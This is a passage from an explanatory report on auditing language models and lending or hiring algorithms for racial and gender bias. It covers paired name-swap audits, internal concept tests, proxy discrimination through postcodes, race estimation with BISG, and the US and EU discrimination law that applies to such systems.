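In Olmo-3-32B, an open model, all three shifts were close to zero in the early layers. By the final layer they had reached +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates. The signs of these shifts match the direction of the behavioural changes. Averaged over all layers, however, the shift for disability was positive (+0.049), though still the lowest of the three. Disability also had the lowest average shift in two other models.

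The agreement in the late layers is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure uses the same vectors that produce the answer, so near the output it almost measures the answer. In early layers, the activations may contain plenty of information about disability in a form these vectors don't detect. The method is a paired audit that measures the difference between candidates at every layer. Wang and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so their result shows where that difference becomes visible, but not which internal information causes it.

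They suggest that the training data explains why disability fares worst. In the safety portion of Olmo-3's data, 4.6% of the samples mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Samples that argue for a group's equality are 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This explanation fits the pattern, but with only three groups to compare, many others would too.

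### Why the gaps differ in size

Both the mortgage study and Karvonen and Marks's hiring study tested Gemma-3-12B. The model showed almost no racial gap in mortgages but favoured Black candidates when the hiring prompt contained realistic detail, so the same model can pass one audit and fail another. Tripathy and Buckmann's steering would also have poorly predicted the hiring results, because it suggested that the model's hidden information about race worked against Black applicants. These findings don't contradict each other, since lending and hiring are different tasks, but they show that steering in one task can't replace an audit in another.

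The mix of applicants also affects how often a name changes the decision. In the mortgage study, credit scores ranged from very low to very high, so a name could change the decision in only a few cases. Names changed 1.5% of all decisions. Realistic hiring prompts probably included more borderline candidates.

Wang and colleagues used a more sensitive design, because when a model must choose between two people, even a slight preference can affect the outcome. Their effect of +0.079 on the log-odds means that a Black candidate would win 52% of the time against an equally qualified white one, a gap of 4 percentage points. They describe this as selecting Black candidates 8% more often, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. They also used labels instead of names, which can change the result.

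Some of the variation may come from how closely a prompt resembles a known bias test. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that safety training suppressed stereotypes in tasks that looked like bias tests but left them in other tasks. This could explain why gaps appeared only after Karvonen and Marks made their prompts more realistic. It doesn't explain the direction of the gaps, because a stereotype that training failed to suppress would probably harm Black candidates, and these models favoured them.

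### Reading the two results together

The conclusion depends on the combination of results from the two tests and on the size of the internal edit. An edit is of natural size if it moves the activations about as far as actually changing the name would.

| Paired audit | Internal test | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No gap, with a narrow margin of error | Only oversized pushes change decisions | The model may have a latent capacity for bias, but there is no evidence that it relies on race in the cases tested |
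| Gap | Neutralising the direction closes it and changes little else | The model relies on the signal, and at least part of the effect passes through that direction |
| Gap | Neutralising the direction leaves it in place | The model still relies on the signal, but the direction is wrong or incomplete |
| No gap | An edit of natural size changes decisions | Effects on different applicants may be cancelling out, or the edit may be activating a dormant pathway |
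| No gap | No edit changes decisions | There is no sign of reliance, but a poor direction would give the same internal result |

Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage results belong in the first row. Most of Karvonen and Marks's hiring results belong in the second, but for Gemma-3 12B the edit changed too much else to support that conclusion clearly. In the fourth row, the auditor should check the discordant pairs before concluding that the edit is at fault, because opposite gaps in different jobs can cancel out.

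## Can either test detect reliance through proxies?

A name-swap audit can't detect reliance on a proxy unless the auditor changes the proxy too. A concept test can detect it, but the result depends on the tester's examples and doesn't show whether the model responded to race or to the proxy.

Suppose Lakisha Brown applies for a loan at a bank whose model considers only the applicant's postcode. It rejects everyone in postcode A and approves everyone in postcode B. The bank has 200 applicants:

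| | Live in A (rejected) | Live in B (approved) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Black applicants | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 100 white applicants | 20 | 80 | 80% |

An auditor who changes "Lakisha" to "Emily" but keeps the address will find no discordant pairs, no matter how many pairs they test, even though white applicants are four times as likely to get a loan.

For the concept test, suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂. a₁ is 1 for a typically Black name and 0 for a typically white one, and a₂ is 1 for postcode A and 0 for postcode B. The logit for approval is 1 − 2a₂, which is 1 in B and −1 in A.

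One tester builds a race direction from applications in which half of each group live in A. The group averages are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), so the difference is (1, 0), and moving along it doesn't change the logit. Another tester uses the bank's real applicants, whose averages are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), so the difference is (1, 0.6). Adding it to a white applicant in B lowers the logit from 1 to −0.2, which turns the approval into a rejection. This direction includes the postcode as well as race, much as the "red" direction in an earlier experiment included "triangle". The two results show that the model responds to some difference between the groups other than the name, but they don't identify it.

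The auditor could change the address along with the name. If Lakisha always lives in A and Emily always lives in B, the model favours Emily in every pair. If the auditor instead assigns addresses at random, in proportion to where each group lives, the model favours the white applicant in 64% of pairs and the Black applicant in 4%. This 60-point gap equals the gap in the table.

Either way, the auditor has decided in advance to treat the postcode as part of race. The bank could object that the audit shows only that the model treats people from two places differently. The auditor would then have to explain why they changed the postcode along with the name but kept income and savings the same, when those may also differ between the groups. Testers who signal race through a candidate's college have to defend a similar choice.

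### Why deleting the race field fails

The bank's model never had a race field, so there is nothing to delete. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls the policy of ignoring protected attributes "fairness through blindness" and explains that it fails when other data encode the same attribute, which is known as redundant encoding. This encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists. The best-known example of discrimination through a proxy is redlining, in which lenders avoid certain neighbourhoods.

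Companies can also do this by accident. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how Princeton Review, an American tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online service, depending on the customer's area. Customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to get a higher price, regardless of income. The company probably didn't intend to charge by race, and may have found that people in some areas would pay more.

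*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses a car insurance example to show that leaving out race can even create unfairness. In the example, aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus one point if the driver belongs to that group. An insurer that sees only the car will overcharge the group. Knowing the driver's race would let the insurer subtract the extra point and charge for aggressiveness alone.

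The bank could delete the postcode instead, but it might lose information it has good reason to use. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, points out that property markets rise and fall differently from place to place, which affects the risk of mortgage default. Barocas and Selbst, quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, conclude that removing such variables often makes decisions less accurate for everyone.

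It is also hard to tell whether a postcode is useful in itself or only stands in for race. Suppose 10% of borrowers in A default and 4% of those in B do. These rates might apply to Black and white borrowers alike, perhaps because the main employer in A has closed. Or 12% of Black borrowers and 2% of white borrowers might default wherever they live, perhaps because employers discriminate against Black workers. If 80% of borrowers in A and 20% of those in B are Black, the second explanation also produces rates of 10% and 4%. In the first case the postcode carries information about risk, while in the second it predicts default only because it predicts race. A bank that records only postcodes and repayments would see the same data and build the same model in both cases, so it couldn't tell them apart without data on race.

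### Proxy use as association plus influence

Researchers disagree about what makes using a proxy discriminatory. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys the definitions and finds that some depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on intention.

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) split a program into an intermediate computation and the steps that follow it. They define the program as having *proxy use* of race if the result of that computation is strongly associated with race and has a causal effect on the final decision. In the bank's model, the computation to examine is whether the applicant lives in A.

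The association can be measured in bits. Half of the applicants are Black, so someone who knows nothing else about an applicant has 1 bit of uncertainty about race, as with a fair coin. Learning the postcode makes the odds 80 to 20, which leaves

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

The postcode therefore provides 0.28 bits of information about race, a quantity called mutual information. Datta and colleagues divide this by the uncertainty about race and postcode together, which is 1.72 bits here. The result is 0.16 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect proxy).

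The auditor measures influence by giving each applicant the postcode of another applicant drawn at random and counting how often the decision changes. Half of the applicants live in A, so the new postcode differs from the old one half the time. Each such change reverses the decision, so the influence is 50%.

The auditor has to choose a threshold for each number. With a threshold of 0.1 for both, the bank's model counts as using a proxy for race. If the threshold for association is 0.2, it doesn't, despite the 60-point gap in approvals. A person then has to judge whether any proxy use found is acceptable, which Datta and colleagues leave outside their method.

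Under their definition, a model that takes an address as input isn't necessarily using a proxy. Suppose A and B each contain several streets, and the model approves applicants from a mix of streets that together house both groups equally. An applicant's full address would still predict race, but the result of checking whether their street is on the approved list would not, so the model would not be using a proxy.

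It can also find reliance that doesn't show up in the group approval rates. In a variant of one of their examples, half of the applicants in each postcode are keen to borrow and half are lukewarm. The model approves the keen applicants in B and the lukewarm ones in A. It approves 50% of each racial group, and swapping names changes nothing. But among keen applicants, the approval rate is 20% for Black applicants and 80% for white ones. The association is still 0.16 and the influence is still 50%, so an auditor who can read the code will find the proxy, while one who can't would have to think of breaking down the results by interest in a loan.

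The method needs a sample of applicants with known race, but no theory of why Black and white people live in different places. It mainly requires access to the program, because the verdict depends on how it is written. Two programs that always make the same decisions can therefore get different verdicts. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties that seem reasonable for proxy use.

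This approach resembles a concept test, since association corresponds to encoding and influence to an internal effect. But Datta and colleagues measure both for the same computation, whereas a concept direction may mix several quantities. Their software handles models such as decision trees and logistic regression, which people can break into meaningful steps. It examines one expression at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that add up to a strong one. That would be a serious limitation when testing a language model, which has thousands of activations per layer.

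### Would she have got the loan if she had been white?

Kusner and colleagues start from the applicant instead of the program. A decision is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group, including any changes that would have followed in the rest of her life. With D for the decision, r for her actual race, r′ for another race, x for the rest of her application and U for background factors that race doesn't affect, the condition is

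P(D would be d if race were r | x, r) = P(D would be d if race were r′ | x, r)

for every possible decision d, where U determines what D would be in each case. A name swap holds Lakisha's address fixed. Here, her address may change as well, because she might have lived somewhere else if she had been white.

To calculate this, we need equations for how race affects postcode. Suppose every applicant has a hidden number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, representing everything else that affects where they live. Black applicants live in A if U is below 0.8, and white applicants live in A if U is below 0.2. These rules reproduce the table.

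The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what her application reveals about U. Lakisha is Black and lives in A, so her U lies between 0 and 0.8.
2. Change her race to white in the equations and keep the same U.
3. Work out the new decision. As a white applicant, she would live in A only if U were below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%. There is a 75% chance that she would have lived in B and got the loan.

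The model is therefore not counterfactually fair. But the 75% depends on equations that nobody can check against the table. If white applicants instead lived in A when U was above 0.8, the table would be identical, but Lakisha would certainly have got the loan.

The answer can also change if race doesn't affect where people live. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Suppose the race of Lakisha's mother influenced both Lakisha's race and the family's choice of neighbourhood, but Lakisha's own race had no effect on her address. The bank's model would then pass, despite the same 60-point gap. Kusner and colleagues would respond that her mother's race should count as a protected attribute too. That seems right, but it is a decision about what to protect, which can't be settled from the data.

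### Which causal paths are acceptable?

Under counterfactual fairness, everything that race affects is suspect. In a *path-specific* analysis, the analyst instead judges whether each route by which race could affect the decision is acceptable. For example, race might affect a loan decision through the applicant's postcode, her income, or her postcode's effect on her income.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues propose labelling variables instead of judging every causal path, which they consider tedious. A *resolving variable* is one that race or sex may influence in a way we accept. For example, the University of California, Berkeley once admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts choice of department as a legitimate reason for the gap would call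 it a resolving variable. They call a variable a *proxy* if race influences it and it shouldn't affect the decision.

People can use these labels to judge discrimination in two ways. A sceptic objects to every path from race to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. A more lenient observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. If postcode is the only link between race and the loan decision, a sceptic who considers it a resolving variable will find no discrimination, but a lenient observer who considers it a proxy will object.

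To test for proxy discrimination, the auditor sets the postcode directly, whatever the applicant's race, and checks whether

P(approval | do(postcode = A)) = P(approval | do(postcode = B))

The "do" means that someone sets the value instead of observing it. The bank's model discriminates by proxy because the two sides are 0 and 1. In this simple case, the test is a paired audit that swaps postcodes instead of names.

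The test becomes harder when the postcode affects other inputs. Suppose living in A lowers an applicant's savings by 2 units, and the model adds 3 points per unit of savings. If the bank deletes the postcode, living in A will still lower her score by 6 points through her savings. Kilbertus and colleagues would keep the postcode and add 6 points for people in A, which cancels the effect. To calculate that correction, the bank has to know how much of the difference in savings the postcode causes. Someone has to supply a diagram of what causes what and the size of each effect.

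Kilbertus and colleagues prove that statistics on race, inputs, outcomes and decisions can't generally settle whether race affects a decision through an unacceptable path, because two different causal explanations can produce the same statistics. Datta and colleagues avoid this problem by examining only causes inside the model, but their method can't show why the groups live in different places.

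### Comparing approval rates and regressions

Auditors rarely have an agreed causal diagram, so they often start with outcomes. The usual measure in lending is the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. For the bank, it is 20% / 80% = 0.25, where 1 would mean equal rates. The ratio detects the gap, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a proxy, a real difference in risk, or both.

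Many auditors therefore use regression to compare people with similar risk. The result depends on which variables they include. A regression with race alone finds a 60-point gap in the bank's decisions. If the auditor adds the postcode, the coefficient on race drops to zero, because applicants in the same postcode always get the same answer. The second regression correctly shows that race has no separate effect, but not whether it was fair to control for the postcode.

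Another kind of regression tests the postcode itself. The analyst estimates its coefficient without race, then adds race and checks whether the coefficient changes. Under both of the explanations for the default rates of 10% in A and 4% in B, the postcode's coefficient starts at 6 points. When the analyst adds race, it stays at 6 if the postcode itself affects risk and falls to zero if the postcode only stands in for race.

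In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) applied both kinds of regression to the premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. After controlling for risk and geography, they found that every insurer charged $34 to $158 more a year in minority zip codes than in comparable white ones.

For the coefficient test, the standard formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. Huang and Hooker found a mistake in it. The formula treats the two estimates of a coefficient as independent, but both come from the same list of prices, so their errors largely cancel when one subtracts one estimate from the other. Suppose a coefficient moves by $8, each estimate has a standard error of $10, and the correlation between them is 0.95. The standard formula gives the change a standard error of

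√(10² + 10²) ≈ $14.1

and the correct one gives

√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.95 × 10 × 10) ≈ $3.2

With the corrected formula, a change that had looked like noise was significant for all 34 insurers, and for 16 it was also larger than the study's threshold.

Huang and Hooker had prices by zip code, not by customer, and had to estimate race, so they present the results as an illustration, not as a finding about any insurer. The coefficient test can also miss reliance on a proxy when an auditor applies it to a model's decisions instead of to repayments. In the postcode example, the postcode fully explains every decision, so adding race can't change the postcode's coefficient. The test would find nothing, even if the postcode served only as a substitute for race.

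### Predicting the attribute from the inputs

An auditor can also train a classifier to predict race from the model's inputs. Using postcode alone, the classifier would be right for 80% of the bank's applicants. But it would be just as accurate if the bank's model ignored postcodes and decided by income, so, like a probe, it can't show whether the model uses the information about race that it finds.

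Testing inputs one at a time can also miss a proxy. Suppose people in one group mostly rent in the city centre or own homes in the suburbs, while people in the other mostly own in the centre or rent in the suburbs. Both groups may be equally likely to rent and equally likely to live in the centre, but knowing both whether an applicant rents and where they live reveals a lot about their group.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

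All of these tests need data on race, which American lenders generally may not collect except for mortgages. Auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

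Suppose 60% of people with Lakisha's surname are Black and 40% are white. Of the Black applicants, 80% live in A, and of the white applicants, 20% do. If Lakisha lives in A, the products are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for Black and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for white, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) ≈ 86%. If she lives in B, it is 27%. A later version of the method also uses first names.

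BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, because relatives may share a surname and live near each other. On Florida voter records, BISG assigned the wrong race to 15.1% of people, according to *STRATA* (2025).

Even accurate probabilities can give a misleading gap. Suppose surnames reveal nothing about race, so the estimated probability of being Black is 80% for everyone in A and 20% for everyone in B. An auditor can label each person with the more likely race, or count each person as 80% of one race and 20% of the other. The table compares the results for the bank's model and for a model that rejects every Black applicant and approves every white one.

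| Model | True gap | Gap with likeliest race | Gap with weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects postcode A | 60 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Rejects Black applicants | 100 points | 60 points | 36 points |

Labelling exaggerates the gap for the postcode model because both the label and the decision depend only on the address. It understates the gap for the model that uses race directly because a fifth of the people labelled Black are white and got loans. Auditors who don't know how a model works therefore can't tell whether their estimate is too high or too low.

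Xin and colleagues show that mixing groups tends to shrink estimated gaps towards the majority group, even when most labels are correct. They compared estimated with self-reported race in North Carolina voter records linked to car insurance premiums by zip code. The errors varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and could make gaps look smaller or larger.

The error can be large in real lending data. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites an earlier comparison on small-business loans, in which the gap in approval rates was 1.4 points with weighted BISG probabilities and 2.3 points with race estimated from images.

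### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The bank could look for a model that works about as well and produces a smaller gap in approval rates between groups, instead of arguing about whether the postcode is a proxy for race. To find one, it would train many models with different inputs or settings and compare their accuracy and their approval rates by group. Lawyers call a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap a less discriminatory alternative.

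Suppose the postcode model predicts repayment correctly for 80% of applicants. A second model that uses income and payment history is right for 79%, and approves 45% of Black applicants and 55% of white ones. Switching to the second model reduces the approval gap from 60 points to 10 and lowers accuracy by one point.

There is no settled answer to how much accuracy a lender should give up for a less discriminatory model. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that few lenders apply rigid rules, but several thresholds recur. Some lenders consider an alternative if its accuracy is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, and others if it falls within the current model's margin of error. Some accept a less accurate model as long as it beats an earlier version of their system. Lenders may also consider cost. In an example from *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*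 (2025), a lender prefers its own model, which relies heavily on zip codes, because the less discriminatory model requires it to buy credit reports.

A successful search shows that the bank could have avoided most of the gap, whether or not the postcode counted as a proxy. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the bank may not have searched thoroughly. The best result may also be partly due to luck. If 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the smallest measured gap will typically be about 5 points. The bank should therefore measure the best model's gap again on applicants it didn't use in the search.

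### An audit of 79,251 loans

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had unusually good access to data from an American online lending platform that used neither race nor gender. The data covered 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and included every variable in the platform's risk model. The platform had estimated borrowers' race with BISG and their gender from first names.

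The researchers compared profits across groups because a lender who prices risk correctly should earn similar returns from each. A higher return would suggest that the lender had overcharged that group for its risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men therefore seem to have paid too little, and women too much.

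The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups. Their loans should therefore have earned slightly more than average, so the lender's aim doesn't explain the result.

The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same variables. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted and overestimated how often women did. A second model that also used race and gender corrected both errors. Using it would lower approval rates by 3 points for Black applicants, raise them by 1.5 points for women, and raise interest rates for Black borrowers by 0.8 points. Coots and colleagues note that American law doesn't allow a lender to use such a model.

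Redundant encoding was therefore incomplete here. Even with the platform's full set of variables, the first model couldn't make up for the missing race and gender fields. This wasn't visible in the two models' overall accuracy because their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.665 and 0.667.

The audit covers one lender and relies on estimated race. Comparing profits also can't detect discrimination in who gets a loan. The bank in the postcode example would pass if it charged correct prices in B, because it has no loans in A to compare.

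### Should auditors inspect the inputs?

Gillis argues that regulators should stop trying to make lending fair by controlling what goes into a model, an approach she calls the input fallacy. To test the approach, she built a hypothetical lender from real mortgage applications in Boston and simulated default rates.

She left out a protected attribute and tried to predict it from the remaining variables. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the area's median age and 0.9 for marital status. Then she dropped race and the ten variables most correlated with it from the lender's model. The difference in predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers shrank but didn't disappear. Part of the reduction occurred because the model lost its ability to distinguish between borrowers of any race.

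Gillis argues that a list of approved inputs wouldn't solve the problem either. Traditional measures such as income also correlate with race, and a fixed list could shut out people whose creditworthiness shows up only in newer kinds of data. Excluding race can also widen the gap between racial groups. For example, if colleges discriminate against minority applicants, a lender that treats college attendance as a sign of ability will underrate minority borrowers who didn't attend, unless it knows their race and can adjust. Gillis therefore proposes that regulators test a model's outputs and compare how it prices loans for similar borrowers.

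In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues defend a test that a company can run on a model's inputs before using the model. As Gillis describes it, the test splits each variable into the part that predicts creditworthiness and the part that doesn't. A variable fails if it still penalises a protected group after the tester has accounted for its predictive value.

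The postcode would fail this test even if it helped predict default. Suppose 10% of people in A and 4% of people in B default, whatever their race. Among applicants who would repay, 79% of Black applicants and 19% of white applicants live in A, so the bank would penalise reliable Black borrowers far more often than reliable white ones. A supporter of the test could say that the bank should find a more direct measure of the risk, such as local job losses. Gillis could answer that this measure would probably correlate with race too.

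Her simulation is good evidence against relying on lists of forbidden inputs, although the loan defaults in it were simulated. It is weaker evidence against Datta and colleagues' method, which examines what a model computes from its inputs, including combinations of them. Their example of masked proxy use is also a problem for output tests, because approval rates can be equal even when a rule turns away the Black applicants who most want a loan. An output test could detect that rule only if the regulator knew to compare applicants who were equally keen to borrow.

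## What does the law require to be proved?

American law separates disparate treatment, treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. A bank that rejects everyone in postcode A, without knowing anyone's race, could win a disparate treatment case and lose a disparate impact case. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

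| Claim | What the applicant has to prove | What the company has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | The company treated her worse because of race or sex | Nothing, though it normally has to offer a reason |
| Disparate impact (US employment) | A particular practice causes a gap between groups | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity (the applicant can still win by proving that a less harmful alternative exists) |
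| Direct discrimination (EU, UK) | Facts that suggest she was treated worse because of race or sex | Race or sex played no part |
| Indirect discrimination (EU, UK) | A neutral rule puts her group at a particular disadvantage | The rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim |

### Disparate treatment in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to turn someone away because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers rarely admit to doing so, so applicants usually rely on circumstantial evidence. The Supreme Court set out a way to organise that evidence in McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973), the case of a Black mechanic whom an aircraft manufacturer had refused to rehire:

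1. The applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected her, and that it went on looking for people with her qualifications.
2. The employer gives a lawful reason for the rejection. It has to produce some evidence of that reason, but doesn't have to prove that it was the real one.
3. The applicant proves that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination.

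If Lakisha Brown sued, the company could answer at the second step that its model had given her résumé a low score. She would then have to show that the score depended on her race, or that the company had some other discriminatory reason. The burden of persuasion stays with her throughout, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

"Because of" normally refers to a but-for cause, one without which the decision would have been different. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination, and it described the but-for test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". This is close to what a paired audit does. Race doesn't have to be the only cause. If Lakisha has little experience, but the company would have interviewed a white applicant with equally little, her race is still a but-for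 cause of the rejection.

Treating men and women equally as groups does not excuse an employer that discriminates against individuals. In Bostock, the Court imagined an employer that fires a woman for not being feminine enough and a man for not being masculine enough. That employer has discriminated against both people, even though it treats the two sexes alike as groups. The same reasoning applies to the model that favours men for warehouse jobs and women for reception jobs, even though its overall gender gap is zero.

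An accurate generalisation about a group is not a defence either. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Although the generalisation was true, the Court found that the employer had discriminated against individual women, many of whom would not live longer than the average man.

In Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media (2020), the Court applied the but-for test to section 1981, an 1866 law that forbids racial discrimination in contracts, including loan and employment contracts. A Black-owned television company argued that a complaint need only allege that race played some part in Comcast's refusal to carry its channels. The Court required the company to allege, and eventually prove, that Comcast would have acted differently but for race.

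Congress added an easier standard to Title VII in 1991. An applicant can win by proving that race or sex was a *motivating factor*, even if other factors also motivated the decision. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision without considering race or sex, the court can order it to stop discriminating and to pay the applicant's legal fees, but can't award her damages or the job.

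Changing Lakisha's name to "Emily" raised the logit difference by only 0.1 and the answer was still No, so race was not a but-for cause of her rejection. She could still argue that race was a motivating factor, because it counted against her, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept so small a shift as a motive.

It is also uncertain whose motive a court should look for, since a model has none. In Teamsters v. United States (1977), the Supreme Court called proof of a discriminatory motive critical in disparate-treatment cases, but allowed courts to infer it from differences in treatment. An applicant could argue that Bostock's test concerns only causes, so an employer treats people differently because of race if it acts on model answers that change with race. The employer could reply that the law concerns its own reasons, and that it did not know the model responded to names. That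 defence seems reasonable if the employer took some care in choosing the model. It becomes much weaker if the employer keeps using the model after learning from an audit that it responds to names.

The employer's reason matters even more for proxies. In Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old shortly before his years of service would have qualified him for a pension. The Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, though correlated with it, so a decision based on one isn't necessarily based on the other. It added that an employer could still break the law by using pension status as a stand-in for age. By the same logic, a bank that rejects applicants from postcode A to avoid Black borrowers commits disparate treatment. If it rejects them only because many borrowers there default, an applicant probably has to rely on disparate impact.

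### White and male applicants have the same claim

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for Ohio's youth services department, lost a promotion to a lesbian woman and then lost her own post to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her discrimination claim because she belonged to a majority group and hadn't shown "background circumstances", meaning evidence that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that extra requirement, so Ames still had to prove discrimination, but under the same rules as anyone else.

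The decision matters for language models because most of the recent models that show a gap favour Black and female candidates. If a model rejected a real Todd Baker but accepted the same résumé from Tamika Williams, he would have the same claim as Lakisha Brown, and the company couldn't defend itself by pointing to past discrimination against other groups.

Ames concerned disparate treatment. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch, argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that its reasoning applies equally to disparate impact. The office acknowledges that some scholars, and the US Commission on Civil Rights in 1981, took the opposite view. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the point, but its emphasis on equal protection for every individual makes a rule that protects only some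 groups hard to defend.

European law is similar. In Kalanke (1995), the EU's Court of Justice held that the German city of Bremen could not automatically promote women over equally qualified men in grades where women were underrepresented.

### Disparate impact

The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded more Black than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the lack of intent didn't excuse the requirements.

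Congress put the rules into Title VII in 1991. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the applicant must first prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

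In the warehouse example, the forklift-licence requirement is the practice, and the gap between men and women is easy to show. If the job consists of driving a forklift, the employer should have little trouble justifying the requirement. If the staff drive one only occasionally, a woman without a licence could propose that the employer train people after hiring them. She doesn't have to show that anyone meant to exclude women, but she can't get compensatory or punitive damages, which federal law reserves for intentional discrimination.

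The requirement to identify a particular practice comes from an earlier case, Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), about an Alaskan salmon cannery. Most of the cannery workers were nonwhite, while most of the better-paid staff in other jobs were white. The Court held that this imbalance alone was not enough to prove the workers' case, because they hadn't identified the practice that caused it.

This requirement is hard to meet with a neural network, since an applicant can't point to a single rule inside it. But the 1991 law allows a court to treat the whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. A company could object that researchers can now separate the elements of such models, though the experiments on race directions suggest that they rarely do so cleanly.

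### When the four-fifths guideline and a significance test disagree

The law doesn't define how large a gap has to be. Four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978. As a rule of thumb, the agencies treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. In Castaneda v. Partida and Hazelwood School District v. United States, both decided in 1977, the Supreme Court treated a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" as suspicious.

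To compare the selection rates p₁ and p₂ of groups with n₁ and n₂ applicants, we can calculate

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the selection rate of both groups combined and z is the number of standard deviations. Here are two employers:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio of rates | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | 0.96 |
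| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,800 of 10,000 (48%) | 0.96 | 2.83 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths guideline, but its gap could easily be due to chance. The large employer satisfies the guideline comfortably, though its gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small.

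Models that screen thousands of people will often resemble the large employer. GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit was far too consistent to be due to chance, yet the ratio of its acceptance rates was 0.98. (That audit tested for a swap effect, so its result bears more directly on disparate treatment than on disparate impact.)

The ratio is also an easy test for employers that accept nearly everyone. If an employer rejects 2% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants, Black applicants are five times as likely to be rejected, but the ratio of selection rates is 90 / 98 = 0.92.

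### Fixing one violation by committing another

An employer that finds a gap can't simply adjust the results to remove it. The 1991 law forbids employers to change scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, according to race or sex. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case over the exam.

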